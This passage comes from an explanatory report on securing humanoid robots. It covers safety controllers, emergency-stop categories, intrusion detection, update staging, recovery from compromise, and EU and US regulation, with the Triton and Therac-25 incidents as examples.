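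Locks can also hide what a maker has done. Some trains made by Newag would not start after repairs at independent workshops. In 2023 three Polish security researchers reported finding code that disabled a train if it spent time at certain competitors' sites. Newag denied responsibility and sued the researchers. Mayoral-Vilches and his colleagues had to get round the G1's protections to find out what data it was sending to outside servers. US copyright rules allow good-faith researchers to bypass such locks, but generally not to distribute the tools for doing so.

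Part of this conflict is avoidable. Secure boot requires the maker to sign its software, but not to encrypt it. If the maker leaves the software readable, outsiders can inspect it without being able to install an altered version on anyone's robot. If the maker also publishes the source code and a repeatable way to compile it, they can check that the robot's software was built from that code. Attackers can read the software too, so a maker with few outside testers might see its robots compromised somewhat sooner than if it had kept the software secret.

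Repair and modification are harder to reconcile with security, because they involve changing what the robot runs. Google's Pixel phones offer one compromise. An owner can unlock the phone by confirming on its screen. Unlocking erases the phone's data, so a thief can't use it to read the owner's files, and the phone then shows a warning whenever it starts. The owner can also install their own signing key and lock the phone again, after which it will start only software they have signed.

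A humanoid could work the same way, but its owner could then remove the safety filter, and a visitor in the room might not know. A maker could let owners change the main software while keeping the safety controller locked, or release the unlocking method only when it stops issuing updates. Under the second option, owners would wait years for control of their robots, but they could still repair flaws found after updates end.

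## Limiting harm after a break-in: separation, physical limits, recovery and legal duties

Most of the defences that keep unauthorised software out have failed somewhere, so a careful designer also plans for an intruder who already has root access to the robot's main computer. The intruder can switch off the safety filter and any software emergency stop, and command the joints directly. The parts he can't change from that computer then determine what he can make the robot do.

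### A separate safety controller

In a factory machine, the most important of these parts is the safety controller. On a humanoid it would sit between the main computer and the motors, in hardware of its own, and work like this:

- It measures the speed and current of each joint through its own wiring, so the main computer can't give it false readings.
- It has no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or other network connection. The main computer can ask it to stop the robot but can't ask it to raise a limit.
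- Its limits on speed, torque or force are fixed, and changing them requires opening the robot.
- If a joint exceeds a limit, it cuts off the current that produces torque, whatever the main computer commands.

A program with few inputs is also small, so engineers can check it thoroughly. At the rate of the original seL4 proof, proving a 2,000-line safety program correct would take about five person-years.

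Separate hardware is not enough if an intruder can reach it over a network. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The security firm FireEye described the attack that December and called it Triton. The controllers were separate from the computers that ran the plant, but engineers could reprogram them remotely, and someone had left the key switch in the position that allowed reprogramming. The attackers' software caused a fault that made the controllers shut down the plant, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

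A safety controller can't detect the purpose of a movement, so a robot that stays within every limit can still lock a door, turn on a gas tap or film a bedroom. An intruder can also deliberately exceed a limit to keep the robot stopped, much as researchers repeatedly triggered the Raven II's emergency stop.

### Speed, energy and force

A moving arm's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so halving the speed quarters the energy. Suppose an arm and hand have an effective moving mass of 4 kilograms:

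At 2 metres a second: ½ × 4 × 2² = 8 joules

At 1 metre a second: ½ × 4 × 1² = 2 joules

The braking distance shrinks in the same proportion. If the arm can slow by 10 metres per second every second, it needs 20 centimetres to stop from the higher speed and 5 centimetres from the lower. At 0.25 metres per second, the long-standing speed limit for manually guided industrial robots, the arm would have an eighth of a joule of kinetic energy.

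A speed limit doesn't prevent crushing, because a slow arm can push as hard as a fast one. If the elbow produces 30 newton metres of torque and the hand is 0.3 metres away, the hand presses with 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram sack. A torque limit would reduce the force, but the robot might then be unable to lift a load that heavy. The controller could apply stricter limits only when a person is near, but it would need to detect people with sensors, which an attacker could try to fool.

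*SoK* recommends hard limits at the control level, automated recovery, and checks on sensor data before the robot plans a movement. These recommendations come from a literature review, not from a test of a robot built this way.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is the best-known example of software replacing safety hardware. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the causes in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

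The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, which had to be in place first. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the strong beam from firing without the target. AECL left these out of the new model and relied on software.

In 1986, an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The correction reached only one part of the program, so the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the intended 180. The same error in the Therac-20's software only blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers.

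A different programming mistake caused the last accident. The program skipped a check on the position of the equipment whenever a counter was at zero, and the counter returned to zero after 255. An operator happened to press a button when the counter was at zero. AECL later added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

The Therac-25's operators triggered these rare conditions by accident. An attacker can search for such conditions and trigger them at will, so a humanoid that relies on a software stop is in more danger from an intruder than from its own faults.

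### Stopping a robot that can fall

An industrial arm is bolted to the floor, and its brakes hold it when the power goes off. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its balance, so cutting its power can make it fall. If a 40-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops half a metre, the fall releases about 196 joules (40 × 9.8 × 0.5), nearly 25 times the energy of the arm moving at 2 metres a second. A stiff robot already leaning by five degrees would hit the floor in about a second, and one whose knees buckled would drop sooner. Bao and colleagues say their safety-filter attack could make a robot fall during recovery.

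The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop. On a humanoid they would correspond roughly to these:

| Stop | What the robot does | Main danger | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate shutdown (category 0) | Loses motor power at once | Falls on someone | Only the power switch |
| Controlled sitting (category 1) | Sits or kneels, then loses power | Keeps moving for a few seconds | Motors, balance sensors and the sitting program |
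| Holding position (category 2) | Stands still with the power on | Keeps pressing on a trapped person, or starts moving again | Motors and balance control, for as long as the stop lasts |

The standard accepts only the first two as emergency stops. Sitting down is usually the safer of the two if the robot is standing close to someone. But an intruder can replace the sitting program if it runs on the main computer, so the robot needs a small second computer with its own balance sensor and a stored sitting movement. It also needs a timer that cuts the power after, say, three seconds, even if the robot is still upright. These additions give the maker more hardware and code to get right.

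A simpler method is to connect the motor windings to each other when the power goes off. The motors then resist movement, so the robot sinks instead of collapsing, though it might still topple. Makers can also avoid the problem by using a wide wheeled base. No published tests seem to compare the three stops on a hacked humanoid.

A standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, is still being drafted. In June 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) listed it as a committee draft open for comments. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told a conference that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and hoped to publish it in about May 2028. Novanta,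 a supplier that belongs to the working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them.

The draft applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also excludes robots whose operator alone controls their speed and direction, which probably includes the basic G1.

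### Separating networks and working offline

A safety controller limits movement, but an intruder may also want to steal recordings or attack other machines. Network separation limits which other machines he can reach. A hospital can put its robots on their own network, let them contact only the update server, and stop them from contacting each other. This would make UniBLEed's local-network route much harder to use from elsewhere in the hospital, but its Bluetooth route would still work from the corridor.

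Inside the robot, a small gateway can pass joint commands from the main computer to the motors while blocking new firmware. The Jeep Cherokee had a chip in this position, but the attackers could rewrite its firmware. The HACMS helicopter is better evidence that separation can work, because it flew safely while part of its mission computer was under attack.

A remote attacker cannot reach a robot while it is disconnected, and if the robot can do its job offline, its owner can disconnect it during an attack without losing its use. A robot that goes online for one hour a week is reachable less than 1% of the time, but this figure overstates its protection because an attacker who controls the maker's cloud can leave a command waiting for that hour. Longer gaps between connections also delay repairs.

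### Detecting an intruder

Intrusion detection means watching for signs of a break-in, such as a program that has never run before or a connection to an unfamiliar server. The detector has to run outside the main computer. Otherwise, an intruder with root access could switch it off or change what it reports.

False alarms limit how useful a hacking detector can be. Suppose a maker checks each of its 10,000 robots once a minute, and the detector wrongly raises an alarm once in 100,000 checks. That makes 14.4 million checks and 144 false alarms a day. If one robot a day is hacked, fewer than 1% of the alarms are genuine. A detector that stops the robot automatically would cause 144 unnecessary stops a day.

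In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues made the arms of a Raven II surgical robot jump suddenly by inserting harmful commands after the robot's software had finished its safety checks. They then built a detector that calculated what each command would do to the arms before the motors received it. It detected and blocked harmful commands with an average accuracy of 90%. That result supports putting the last check as close to the motors as possible. But predicting the movements of a walking robot among people is harder, and 90% accuracy on individual commands would be far too low for a detector that checks thousands a minute.

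### Moving-target defence

Moving-target defence means repeatedly changing parts of a system, such as its network addresses or memory layout, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, compare it to the shell game, in which someone hides a pea under one of three cups and shuffles them. The approach is based on the premise that perfect security is impossible, and is meant to make attacks take more effort. An attacker who has to keep searching is also easier to notice.

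Repeatedly moving a program to a new address only doubles the average work for an attacker who has to guess where it is. If the program could be at any of 65,536 addresses and doesn't move, an attacker who tries them in turn will find it after about 32,768 attempts on average. If it moves after every attempt, he needs an average of 65,536. Most of the protection therefore comes from hiding the program among many addresses. Moving it helps more if an attack has several stages and each move makes the attacker start again.

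Cho and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 120 security experts assessed 39 such techniques. The experts rated rearranging memory addresses among the best for its cost and rearranging networks the worst. The study measured effectiveness only by the extra work for the attacker, and it relied on opinions instead of testing the techniques against attacks. Laflamme's later attack on the G1 was a small practical test, and the robot's randomised memory addresses did not stop it.

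None of this would have stopped UniPwn, because the shared key worked wherever the program was in memory. Changing network settings while a robot is walking might also delay messages it needs for balance. For humanoids, moving-target defence beyond the usual randomised addresses is mostly a proposal.

### Limits on commands to a whole fleet

A maker can also limit how many robots one account, key or update can affect in a given time. If DJI's servers had let each account control no more than ten vacuums, Azdoufal's app would have reached ten instead of about 7,000. Someone who took over the servers could remove that limit, so the robots need their own limits.

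Each robot could wait a random time of up to seven days before installing an update. Twelve hours after a malicious update appeared, about 7% of the robots would have installed it, or roughly 7,100 in a fleet of 100,000. The maker could use the remaining time to withdraw it. Urgent repairs would be equally slow, unless the maker could skip the delay with a second signing key kept offline.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, without this kind of delay. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company later began to release such updates in stages. Staged releases don't help against a worm, which spreads without using the update system.

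### Restoring known-good software

To remove an intruder, the owner or maker has to replace whatever the intruder changed. A robot can keep a signed copy of its software in memory that the main computer can't write to, and reinstall it on request. The robot also has to erase any programs and settings the intruder added, such as the program Laflamme planted on the Go2. The maker should replace the robot's keys too, because the intruder may have copied them.

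Restoring a robot's software without repairing the flaw leaves it open to the same attack. Restarting a device infected with Mirai removed the malware, but if the device still had its factory password, another infected device could find and reinfect it within minutes.

An intruder with root access can also refuse a command to reinstall. In *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (2019), Meng Xu and colleagues presented a way round this called CIDER:

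1. A protected timer in the device counts down to a reset.
2. A server regularly sends a signed message that postpones the reset.
3. If the administrator finds a break-in, the server stops sending these messages.
4. The device resets, and protected start-up code installs the repaired software before anything else can run.

Malware on the main computer can't forge the message or stop the timer. The researchers built working versions for three small computers, including one from the Raspberry Pi family, and found that they slowed normal operation very little.

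Nobody appears to have tried this on a humanoid. A sudden reset would cause the same problem as cutting the power, so the robot would have to sit down first, controlled by something other than the compromised computer. Someone with a radio jammer could also force a reset by blocking the server's messages, so the timer would have to allow for ordinary network failures.

### Duties on makers in the European Union

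The EU now requires makers to do some of this by law. Two regulations matter most for humanoids, and their duties begin on different dates:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that can connect to another device or a network. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another way to reduce the risk. These reporting duties apply even to products sold before the Act's main duties begin.

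Under the act, a vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Laflamme tested UniBLEed with permission, so his report alone would not have started the 24-hour deadline.

From 11 December 2027, makers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also reduce the effect of any incident and provide security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product will have a shorter life. Regulators can fine makers up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties give makers a reason to repair more of the flaws that researchers publish. But a robot that reaches the market before that date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

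The Machinery Regulation deals with physical danger. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date officially corrected from 14 January. Under its rule on "protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate changes, and the machine must record evidence of any intervention in that software. Its control system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". It is unclear how far this last duty covers an owner who alters his own robot, because he isn't obviously a third party. The regulation doesn't require a separate safety controller, although one could help a maker comply.

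ISO 10218:2025, the revised standard for industrial robots, is voluntary unless a customer or a law requires it. It covers cybersecurity where it affects safety, but BSI, the British standards body, says the standard does not address the risks of a robot moving around. A reader commenting on The Robot Report interprets the standard's new definition as including a humanoid's arms but not its walking. Until ISO 25785-1 comes out, a maker can therefore follow an established standard for a factory humanoid's arms but not for its balance. ISO refers makers of robots for homes and other non-industrial places to an older standard, ISO 13482.

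### US measures on foreign-made robots

The main US restriction depends on where a company makes its robots. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of radio equipment, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The notice, FCC (2026), quotes a government finding that someone could use such robots for surveillance or "remotely commandeer" them. New models on the list can't get the radio approval required for US sale. The rule covers ground-based mobile devices over 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including those that American companies build abroad, according to Mondaq's *The FCC's Next Move On Supply Chain Security*.

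Makers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption. The first two exemptions went in September to a Swedish maker of robot mowers and an Indian maker of warehouse robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. Applicants need a plan for moving production to the United States.

The place of manufacture is a poor guide to a robot's security. A factory in Ohio could give every robot the same key, and the Vision 60, which has an unprotected administration page, is made by an American company. The rule makes more sense as protection against a foreign government that orders a maker to misuse its update server, because a signature check can't stop an update that the maker has signed.

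Models approved before 28 July can stay on sale. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) reports that a waiver allows certain software and firmware updates to continue until at least 1 January 2029. A company that buys one of these robots at the end of 2026 and keeps it for eight years can count on the waiver for only the first two. Known flaws could go unrepaired after that if the regulator doesn't extend the waiver, even though the rule is meant to improve security. Further exceptions are possible, since in November the regulator allowed hardware changes to an already approved robot for the first time, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

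Other measures are pending:

- The American Security Robotics Act would ban federal agencies from buying or using ground robots made by companies from China and other designated adversaries. Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026) reports exceptions for military and police research, provided the robots can't exchange data with China. According to Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears*, private buyers would be unaffected.
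- The GUARD Act would make federal agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from those countries. Any robot they had not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026). A House subcommittee discussed the bill in July.
- The House has passed a bill that would ban the military from using Chinese robots, as reported by Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*. In early December, congressional leaders had still not released the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.
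- A presidential proclamation of 28 October declared imports of robots and industrial machinery a threat to national security. Mintz notes that it has not yet changed any tariffs or quotas.

On 2 December, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. The standard would require encryption of stored biometric data, irreversible erasure of all data before a robot is scrapped, and a unique "tamper-proof" identifier for each robot. An identifier can help investigators trace a robot after an attack, but it doesn't limit what an intruder can make the robot do.
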